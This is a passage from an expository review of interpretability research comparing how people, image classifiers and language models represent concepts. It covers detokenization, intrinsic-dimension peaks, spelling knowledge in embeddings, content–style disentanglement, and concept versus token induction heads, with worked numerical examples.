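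They used an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one that differs most from the others. The human data were 4.7 million existing judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, they took the activations of the layer before the output for 24,102 pictures of the same objects. In each of 20 million triplets, they computed the dot product of the activations for every pair and treated the pair with the highest value as the most similar, which made the third picture the odd one out.

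The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict these choices. Each object gets a weight on every dimension. The weights cannot be negative, and the method pushes most of them to zero. A case with two dimensions, "food" and "round", shows how this works. Suppose an apple has the weights (2, 1), a loaf of bread (2, 0) and a ball (0, 2). The similarity of apple and bread is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, that of apple and ball is 2, and that of bread and ball is 0. The ball is the odd one out, and the model gives this choice a probability of

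e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.87

If the weights were (1, 2) for the apple, (1, 0) for the bread and (0, 2) for the ball, the apple and the ball would be the most similar pair and the bread would be the odd one out. So the method can use the choices to estimate how much weight people or networks give to each property.

The method produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two experts classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear by looking at the pictures with high weights on it, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed in 82% of cases, and a third person settled the rest. Only five of the human dimensions (7.35%) and six of the network's (8.57%) were unclear. Most of the other human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed, while VGG-16's were mostly visual or mixed. The difference was even larger when the researchers counted which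 dimension mattered most for each choice.

Dimensions that seemed to match between people and the network often differed in detail. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but it also gave high weights to cages and mesh and very low weights to some animals. An expert who sees only the highest-scoring pictures may therefore call such a dimension semantic when the network is responding to a visual feature that many animals share. People and the network also often based the same choice on different dimensions.

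The comparison between people and VGG-16 is not entirely even. People knew what the objects were for, and being asked about similarity encourages them to use that knowledge. VGG-16 had no training in judging similarity, and the researchers calculated its choices from one layer. Mahner and colleagues note that people, too, might depend mainly on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance, so the result may not extend to recognition. The experts were members of the researchers' laboratory, but a separate text-based check gave a similar pattern.

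VGG-16 is also an old network, first described in 2014. Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in four other networks. It was weaker in CLIP, which suggests that learning from captions makes a representation more semantic, though CLIP also differs from VGG-16 in architecture and amount of training data. Kim and colleagues found that DINOv2 and several versions of CLIP favour shape over texture, but this does not show that their dimensions are more semantic, since shape is visual too. Researchers would have to repeat the odd-one-out analysis on current models to find out whether they have become more like people in this respect.

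A model with a visual bias can still represent semantic information. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and training. The dimensions these networks shared captured higher-level semantic properties as well as simple image statistics.

### Does a correct label show a conceptual strategy?

A correct label is weak evidence of a conceptual strategy, because a network can often get the label right from very little information. The clearest example is BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that sees only small patches of an image and cannot use their arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues report that with patches 9 pixels wide, the correct class was among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures, out of a thousand possible classes. When they trained and tested the same design on pictures in the style of paintings,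 this fell to 10%.

A preference for shape would not show whether a network has concepts either, because under Block's distinction, a network that matches outlines has a category but not necessarily a concept. Relying on texture also doesn't rule out having a concept. A person who recognises an elephant from a close-up of its skin relies on texture but still has the concept of an elephant, because they can infer that the animal is heavy, breathes air and would not fit in a car. An image classifier produces a label but no such inferences from it.

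## Where does a language model turn tokens into words and meanings?

When a tokenizer splits a rare word, the language model has to put the pieces back together, a process called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness", so that no piece contains the root "happy".

Two parts of each transformer layer could help turn tokens into words and meanings. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing hidden state. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, "un" and "h" receive no information from "appiness", so the model can combine all the pieces of "unhappiness" only at the last piece or later.

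### The inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the hidden states of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into pieces and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier judged whether each item was a word by comparing the last piece's hidden state with its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. On the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%. Those earlier pieces also often occur together in real words, so familiar combinations of pieces do not explain the higher accuracy on the last piece.

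The researchers tested which word the last piece represents by putting its hidden state in place of X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the state at "appiness" stands for the whole word, the model should write "unhappiness". States from layers 5 to 7 produced the right word in 64% of cases, and 77.4% of words could be recovered from at least one layer. The model may not represent the other 22.6% as units, or this prompt may fail to bring them out.

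In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word attends to the first piece much more strongly than a single-token word attends to the word before it. In later layers, it attends to the first piece less than a single-token word attends to the word before it.

To test the role of the feed-forward networks, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then deleted the feed-forward outputs that most resembled the vector for the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs changed almost nothing. This test is partly circular, because they chose the outputs by their resemblance to the vector they then looked for. To avoid this problem, they also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split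 in two. It answered 88% correctly without deletions, 74% after random deletions and 41% after the targeted ones, so it does use these outputs.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model looks up words in an "inner lexicon" stored in its feed-forward weights.

### Four stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made detokenization the first of four stages that they believe many language models share:

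- Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering builds up information about the text, with little progress towards predicting the next token.
- Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through, when many components each favour particular next tokens.
- Residual sharpening removes features that no longer help and settles the prediction.

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except that accuracy collapsed when the first layer was deleted. This collapse is weak evidence for detokenization, because deleting the layer would also disturb words that the tokenizer had left whole. Better evidence is that attention to the five preceding tokens is highest in the early layers. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis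 and note that they overlap.

### Finding word pieces in the weights

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for the first step without running a model on any text. They studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve attention heads, units that each compute attention separately. GPT-2 adds a vector e for the token to a vector p for its position, so the attention score between a token i and an earlier token j splits into parts. Leaving out scaling factors,

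score(i, j) = e_i W e_jᵀ + p_i W p_jᵀ + four other terms

where W is a matrix learned by the head. The first term depends on which two tokens they are, and the second on where they stand. When the researchers calculated the first term between "iens" and every entry in the vocabulary, the highest value in one head belonged to "sap", which completes "sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", which completes "Aliens". Another head paired "tarian" with "Liber". The terms that involve only positions mostly favoured nearby tokens.

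An example with invented scores shows why both preferences matter. In "the sap that Homo sapiens tapped", "iens" follows two copies of "sap". Suppose a match adds 3 to a token's score, and nearness adds 2 for the adjacent "sap", 1 for "Homo" and 0 for the distant "sap". The adjacent "sap" then scores 5, the distant one 3 and "Homo" 1. Among these three tokens, the adjacent "sap" gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³ + e¹), or about 0.87, and the distant one gets about 0.12.

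The head that completes "sapiens" also links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it seems to have learned frequent pairs of tokens in general. The analysis doesn't show how the model avoids merging neighbouring words that should stay separate, and it covers only one layer of one old model.

### Two steps in layer 1 of Llama 2

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the role of attention from that of the feed-forward network. They split words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token into pieces. To measure how well the model recovered each word, they took the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the hidden state of the last piece and that of the intact word. This score predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top guess for the next token matched its guess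 after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", for example, the model predicted "raft" or "iet" next, as if "d" began "draft" or "diet".

In one experiment, they paired splits that share their last piece but differ in success. "Po|or" scores 0.91, while "err|or" scores only 0.48. They took the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) at "or" in the successful run and inserted it into the failed run. The final state moved towards "poor", although the input still read "err|or". On average over such pairs, similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, while the successful run itself reached 0.91. The patch therefore closed

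(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) ≈ 53%

of the gap. In pairs of ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same intervention closed only about 6% on a similar measure, so this transfer is much more important inside words than between them.

The other experiment used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo|lder", which succeeds, and "fo|od", which fails. Patching the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and patching the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention evidently carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

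Busigin and Pinter argue that this combination is continuous and not a lookup, contrary to Kaplan and colleagues. When they multiplied the feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 1, the similarity score rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. But if the network looked up a stored vector and added it to the hidden state, scaling that vector would also change the score smoothly. The test therefore shows that later layers respond gradually to the output, but gives little evidence of how the network computed it.

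Kaplan and colleagues could identify most words only from about layer 5 onwards, but this need not conflict with the other study's result at layer 1. They were testing whether the word was already complete, while a patch at layer 1 tests whether the remaining layers can complete it.

The model uses more layers for words split into more pieces. Patching the entire hidden state of the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces relay some of the information. If the model handles "unhappiness" the same way, some of the information about "un" reaches "appiness" through "h". Busigin and Pinter could not test this, because their method compares each split word with a single-token version of it. It is therefore still unknown whether the mechanism extends to words like "unhappiness", which have no such version and so always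 reach the model in pieces.

They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but at different speeds. Some of the models use rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend directly on the distance between tokens. Others learn a separate vector for each position and must compute distances from those vectors. BLOOM uses a third method, ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with the distance between tokens.

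| Position encoding | Models | Layer by which 80% of the gap closes, two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the difference as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since OPT-6.7B, one of the larger models, was the slowest on two-piece words. GPT-J, which is rotary, needed 1 layer, while GPT-Neo needed 5 despite having the same training text and tokenizer. The proposed explanation is that rotary attention can pick out the preceding token in one step, which is plausible but untested. The slower group also includes two larger versions of GPT-2, where patching the whole hidden state at layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. So the pairings that Kamoda and colleagues found in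 the smallest GPT-2 are probably only the start of a longer process.

### When sentences become abstract

The meaning of a sentence also depends on how its words fit together. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension to look for the layers that compute this. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. For example, a tangled wire sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it.

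Researchers can estimate this number from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power d. If a point's k-th nearest neighbour is at distance r_k and its 2k-th nearest at r_2k, then

d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r_2k / r_k)

A ratio of 1.41 gives a dimension of 2, and 1.07 gives about 10. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical refinement of this idea on five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three collections of text and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the states' intrinsic dimension was only in the tens.

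In all five models the dimension rose to a peak and then fell. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low throughout. It was also low early in the training of Pythia, the model whose intermediate versions were available, and the peak grew as training continued. The peak therefore depends on something the model has learned about connected text.

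Around the peak, probes became worse at determining how long a sentence was or whether it contained a given word. They were at or near their best at telling whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it was coherent and whether it put two events in a plausible order. Different prompts almost surely still have different hidden states at these layers, so the surface information is still there but harder to read. Information about individual words became easier to read again after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to produce a word.

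OPT peaked much later than the others, in layers 17 to 23. It is the only one of the five with learned positions, and it was the slowest at detokenization in Busigin and Pinter's comparison. Assembling words late might delay everything that depends on them, though one model is not enough to establish this.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset of the peak and prediction error. The correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and text, but only five different models. An earlier study by Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues had instead located semantic information in a low-dimensional phase. Valeriani's team averaged over all the tokens in a sequence and used a different kind of probe, so it remains unclear whether abstraction requires high dimension or the two merely occur together in the last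 token.

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compared the peak with activity in human brains. Three people listened to 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. For every layer of four language models, the researchers fitted linear models that predicted activity at each point in the brain from the layer's hidden states for the same words. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. The relationship was weak in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound.

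In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted brain activity best. From that layer on, the model's next-token prediction improved sharply while the match with the brain declined. Cheng and Antonello infer that brains and language models resemble each other because both build up abstract information, not because both predict the next word. Their inference is reasonable but indirect, and they warn against drawing conclusions about brain mechanisms from such similarities. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so any two quantities that rise and fall smoothly around the middle of a network will correlate strongly. One alternative measure of dimension also showed no correlation in Pythia.

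### Meaning before context

A language model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its static embedding. This vector already contains a good deal of meaning before attention adds any context, although these results could suggest that the model starts with bare symbols and adds meaning layer by layer.

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used an algorithm to sort the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters by distance. They set aside 74 clusters that consisted mostly of symbols, word parts or variants of a single word. Some of the others reflected form or grammar, such as capital letters or the ending "-ing", but they judged 67 to be clear groupings by meaning, including body parts, family relations, clothing and words about smell.

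Because they named these clusters by hand, they also compared them with people's ratings of thousands of words. In one cluster, with words such as "horrible" and "disgusting", 79% of the rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of rated words overall. Concreteness ratings were unusually distributed in 60 clusters, and pleasantness ratings in 27. The evidence for iconicity, a resemblance between a word's form and its meaning, was weak. Any of the clusters may also reflect some other property that correlates with the rating.

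The study tested meaning eliminativism, the view in the philosophy of language that words have no stored meanings and speakers work out what a word means on each occasion. RoBERTa does not work this way, because its static embeddings store some meaning rather than serving only as placeholders, though much of a word's meaning may still depend on context. The embeddings were learned from a vast number of contexts, so they are "raw" only relative to the text the model is currently reading.

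This doesn't conflict with the middle-layer peak, because Cheng and colleagues tested properties of whole sentences, such as grammar and coherence, which no single token's embedding can supply. It is also compatible with detokenization, since the embedding of "dog" can carry a whole word's meaning, but the embedding of "h" cannot identify "unhappiness".

### The letters inside a token

Tokenization hides spelling from a language model. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small nonlinear classifiers to decide from a token's static embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a classifier could do well just by detecting length. To prevent this, they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. Accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1%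 for BERT, compared with 50% for guessing.

To find out where this knowledge comes from, they trained a small model once on ordinary text and once on text in which a fixed random string replaced each token's spelling. This change preserved grammar and meaning but broke their link to spelling. The classifier's score fell from 66.7% to 53.8%, so much of the knowledge comes from regularities between form and meaning, such as shared endings.

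The classifier still scored 58.2% when every letter was replaced at random, which left no language to learn from. The remaining clue came from the tokenizer, which builds tokens by merging pairs of letters or strings in a fixed order. This order affects which pieces can follow one another. If the tokenizer merges "b" and "c" early, for example, a piece ending in "b" will rarely come before a piece starting with "c" in the same word. So a model that learns which tokens follow which also learns a little about their letters.

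Models can often spell tokens even when most of the letters can't be reliably recovered from the tokens' embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters three examples of spelling and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 59%. Yet probes on the static embeddings reliably found only the first letter, with over 80% accuracy in three of the models, and did worse at each later position. These probes were nonlinear, and a linear classifier could not extract the letters, so in the terms used here the first letter is recoverable from the embedding but not readable.

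The letters became much easier to detect at what Hiraoka and Inui call a "breakthrough" layer, a little before the middle of LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. But they took the hidden states at the point where the model was about to write the next letter, so the probe may be detecting the coming output. Its success doesn't show that the model holds the complete spelling whenever it reads the word. If the model doesn't, that may help explain why earlier studies found that models that can spell a word in order often fail to name the letter at a given position. The models tested are small by current standards, so the exact scores are weak evidence about today's best systems.

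Engineers can also give a model the letters of each token directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding letter-level structure to token embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

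## Can surface form and meaning be separated within one representation?

The hidden state that a language model computes for "Paris" is a list of numbers that may encode both that Paris is a city in France and that the word starts with a capital P. To separate meaning from surface form, a researcher would have to split the hidden state into a part that varies with the meaning and a part that varies with the wording. Mathematicians studied a general version of this problem, mostly with images in mind, before anyone tried it on language models.

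### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the split

Suppose that an object's size and brightness vary independently from picture to picture. Disentanglement is the attempt to train a network so that one activation tracks size and another tracks brightness. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled pictures alone, without assumptions about the data or limits on the network. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999.

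A rotation shows where the difficulty lies. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and define two mixtures of them:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. An object with z = (1, 1), which is large and bright, has u = (1.41, 0). The mixtures u₁ and u₂ could have produced any collection of pictures that z₁ and z₂ could have produced, so the pictures alone give a network no basis for choosing one description over the other. The argument extends to other distributions, because one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, mix the two and then undo the stretching.

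### What altered copies can isolate

Pairs of pictures that share something provide the missing information. Models such as DINOv2 learn from such pairs by matching altered copies of one picture, for example cropped or recoloured ones. A theorem about this method comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They call whatever the alterations never change "content" and whatever the alterations may change "style". For a picture x, its altered copy x̃ and a network g, training minimises

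E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the two representations. H is the entropy, which is high when the representations of different pictures are spread evenly over the available range.

Suppose a picture has one content factor c and one style factor s, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network outputs one number in that range. The output s does badly on the first term because s changes between copies. A constant output does perfectly on the first term but has the lowest possible entropy. The output c/2 also does perfectly on the first term, but it uses only half the range, which lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69. The outputs c and 1 − c do best on both terms, so training recovers content only up to a reversible relabelling. With several content factors, the relabelling can be complicated and nonlinear, so content may be hard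 to read from the output even though the theorem shows that it can be recovered.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each picture corresponds to exactly one combination of factors, and the two vary smoothly together.
- All combinations of factors can occur.
- The alterations never change the content.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and it can move to any value close to its old one.
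- The output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors.

Under these conditions, an output that depended on style at all would vary with it over a whole region of style values. Alterations would sometimes move a picture within that region, and the two copies would then get different representations. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. If the output has too many dimensions, the network encodes style in the spare ones, because this raises the entropy.

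Unlike most earlier results, the theorem allows content and style to depend on each other. This is realistic, but it means that a representation of content alone can still carry information about style. In a simulation with five content and five style factors, a readout of the network's output explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every condition. It explained 7% of the variation in style when the factors were independent, and 80% when style depended on content. The 80% figure does not require the network to have stored style separately, because content can help predict style, just as knowing that a picture shows a lemon helps predict that it is mostly yellow.

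The theory fits results on altered images less closely. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven objects, including a teapot and a cow, with known positions and colours. They trained a convolutional network on altered copies of these images and scored how well readouts could recover each property, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Alteration | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
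|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Recolouring removed hue from the representation and cropping removed position, as intended. The representation should also have kept the object's class, since neither alteration changes it, but it kept the class well only when the researchers combined the two. They suspect that with one alteration alone, the network matched the copies using other properties the copies shared. When they changed the factors directly and rendered a new picture, the representation kept the class every time.

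In this theory, "content" is whatever the designer's alterations leave unchanged, so the choice of alterations sets the boundary between content and style that the mathematics then identifies. For example, if an engineer recolours photographs of skin, redness becomes style, even if a doctor needs it for the diagnosis. Treating colour as style may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw colours shift in reconstructions from DINOv2.

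### Two routes for copying text

A language model has no predefined boundary between surface form and meaning. But some of its predictions depend on exact wording and others only on meaning, and it could use different components for each.

Copying is a convenient test of whether surface form and meaning can be separated. Induction heads are attention heads that copy earlier text. Suppose the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears a second time, an induction head attends to the "ax" that followed it before and makes "ax" more likely to come next. This token-by-token copying doesn't help translate a four-token French word into a two-token English word.

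Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy whole words. They gave a model a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. They also made a corrupted prompt with a different first half, so that the model had nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact run, at the last token before "waxwing" was due to reappear, and inserted it into the corrupted run. They then supplied "w" and checked whether "ax" had become more likely. If it had, the head's output carried information about a token two steps ahead, which suggests that the head copied the word as a unit. With random tokens in place of a word, the largest effects two steps ahead were at most a third as large.

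Heads that copy single tokens were identified by using random sequences and measuring each head's effect on the very next token. The resulting ranking of token heads had little overlap with the ranking of concept heads. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which is tokenized as "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". This fits the evidence on detokenization, since the model assembles the word at its last token.

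Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. With its top concept heads disabled, Llama-2-7B became much worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. With its top token heads disabled, it failed to copy random tokens but could still translate. It could copy lists of English words in either condition, since either kind of head is enough for that. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence that two functions depend on separable mechanisms, because a general loss of ability would not produce it.

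Some of the models' errors also preserved meaning while changing form. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a literary sentence instead of copying it, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and reordering the clauses. In the same condition, Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with the same purpose. Feucht and colleagues compare these errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

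The paraphrases are selected examples, and disabling 32 heads worked best because disabling many more stopped the copying altogether. The paraphrase of the literary sentence also left out a phrase, so it lost some of the meaning. Token heads and concept heads aren't fully separate either. Some heads serve both functions, the effects are weaker for single-token words, and the results of disabling token heads are less clear in Pythia, one of the four models tested. Still, the word-list experiments used 1,024 prompts per task, and all four models lost the ability to translate when their concept heads were disabled.

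### Athens − Greece + China

A head can only pass on what it extracts from a hidden state, so its weights show which part of the state it reads. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used this to isolate meaning for word-vector arithmetic of the "king" and "queen" kind. Each head has a matrix V that extracts information and a matrix O that writes it back, and the product OV describes the head's whole effect on the information it moves. For the capitals of Greece and China, the procedure has five steps:

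1. Run Llama-2-7B on "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and so on, and record the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer.
2. Add up the OV matrices of the 80 highest-ranked concept heads. The sum L is the "concept lens".
3. Multiply every recorded hidden state by L.
4. Take the result for Athens, subtract the one for Greece and add the one for China.
5. Find the closest vector among all the words in the task. The answer is correct if that word is Beijing.

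The reported accuracy of this arithmetic is 80%, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. On capitals, it did as well as the model does when prompted with five examples.

A lens can help, as in this invented example with three numbers per word. The first number distinguishes China (1) from Greece (0), the second distinguishes capitals (1) from countries (0), and the third records some feature of spelling. Let Athens be (0, 1, 3), Greece (0, 0, 0), China (1, 0, 0) and Beijing (1, 1, 0). Athens − Greece + China gives (1, 1, 3), which is 3 away from Beijing but only 1 away from Athens, so the answer is wrongly Athens. A lens that sets the third number to 0 makes the result equal to Beijing. Feucht and colleagues found that on some tasks, the wrong answers were often one of the words in the original sum.

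The same method with token heads gives a "token lens", which works better for changes in a word's written form, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance". A lens built from all the model's heads did worse than the better of these two lenses on most tasks, so the choice of heads matters. Both lenses consist of weights the model already had, so neither was trained on analogies.

Each lens defines a "subspace" only in a loose sense. With 80 heads, it uses all 4,096 dimensions to some extent, emphasising certain directions without strictly removing the others. Feucht and colleagues therefore cut each lens down to its strongest directions and found that as few as 256, a sixteenth of the total, were enough to maintain accuracy on each kind of arithmetic. The directions used for meaning and those used for form may still overlap.

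### Words, classes and combinations

The overlap between such parts is the main subject of Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*. Linguists have long disagreed about whether people store a regular form such as the verb "walk" as a whole, or derive it from the word and the general category of verbs. Houghton and colleagues asked this about language models. They averaged the hidden states of each word i in each grammatical class c and split the average into four parts:

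M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word contributes in any class (the item effect), β(c) is what the class contributes for any word (the class effect), and γ(i, c) is the remainder (the interaction). This α is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' alignment score. An invented example with a single activation shows the calculation.

| Use | Activation | Overall average | Item effect | Class effect | Interaction |
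|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" as a noun | 2 | 6 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| "walk" as a verb | 6 | 6 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| "run" as a noun | 4 | 6 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| "run" as a verb | 12 | 6 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Using the word as a verb adds 8 to the activation for "run" but only 4 for "walk", so there is an interaction. If the last activation were 8, both words would gain 4 and the interaction would be 0 everywhere. The size of a component is its share of the sum of squared effects. The squares sum to 16 for the item effect, 36 for the class effect and 4 for the interaction, so the interaction's share is 4/56, or 7%.

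Houghton and colleagues applied this to six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs. To avoid mistaking chance differences between sentences for an interaction, they estimated each component on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common. At the deepest layer, the item effect made up 66 to 85% of the total, the class effect 4 to 8% and the interaction 10 to 24%. For 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, the interaction was smaller, at 5 to 9%. In both cases, the interaction was almost absent before the first layer, where a word has the same embedding in every sentence.

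The item and class effects had nearly perpendicular directions. Less than 1% of the item effect lay along the class direction, though this was still 4 to 13 times as much as would lie along a random direction. The interaction was clearly not perpendicular to the other two effects. Between 7 and 24% of it lay in the space they span, compared with at most 6% expected by chance.

So a researcher can remove the direction that separates nouns from verbs and lose almost no information about which word it is. But this doesn't remove all the information about class. After removing the shared class direction, Houghton and colleagues trained probes to distinguish a single word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probes still reached 90% and 94% accuracy in the two largest models, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the surrounding words could produce such a result, but the researchers estimate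 that context explains only a small part of the interaction at the deepest layer.

These results also bear on Yang and colleagues' measure of abstraction. Because the interaction for nouns and verbs is larger than the class effect, the noun-to-verb steps for two different words should have an average cosine below about ½, so words only partly share a "verb" direction in these models.

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class added up with no interaction. Even on those languages, networks with rectifiers often developed a small interaction, which purely linear networks could not do. Likewise, the species and colour of the four animals add up exactly only before rectification. Some of the mixing between a word and its class may therefore come from the network's nonlinear steps rather than from irregularities in the language.

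### Looking for separate subspaces

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for separation by training a matrix to rewrite a network's activations in three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only sorts the existing neurons into groups, an orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew it.

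In a representation with two neurons, if one carries content + style and the other carries content − style, labeling each neuron as content or style cannot separate content from style, but rotating the representation can. If one neuron carries content and the other carries content + style, subtracting the first from the second isolates style, but a rotation is not enough to separate them because the readouts for content and style are not perpendicular.

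To test vision models, Saha and colleagues repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings. They trained one block to match pictures of the same scene and another to match pictures in the same style. They then looked up each new picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. When they only sorted the neurons of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 16 with a general matrix. The corresponding ratios for shared content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. ResNets were an exception, with weak results for style in every block.

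In language models, a meaning block learned to match paraphrases, and a syntax block learned to match sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. With a general matrix, the syntax block was far better than the meaning block at finding sentences with the same structure. The meaning block had a smaller advantage at finding paraphrases, which the syntax block found about a third as often. Paraphrases tend to share words, so the meaning block may have relied partly on vocabulary.

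The researchers tested the blocks in the vision and language models only by looking up neighbours, which doesn't show that the models use the blocks separately. But they did intervene on small recurrent networks, one of which had to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Deleting the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%, and deleting the colour block had the opposite effect. Neither sorting neurons nor rotating the space produced this separation. An older method had found single directions that predicted the strength of motion and colour well, but deleting one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the network hardly used the information on them.

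### Can a flexible map find anything?

Saha and colleagues trained their matrices to find a separation, so the matrices could have created it. The same concern applies to powerful probes. Interventions seem to settle it because they test the network's own output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this is not enough. They study causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. In their main language task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. A learned reversible map converts the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold this variable. The researchers replace those coordinates with values from another sentence,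 convert the result back and run the rest of the network. The algorithm passes if the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

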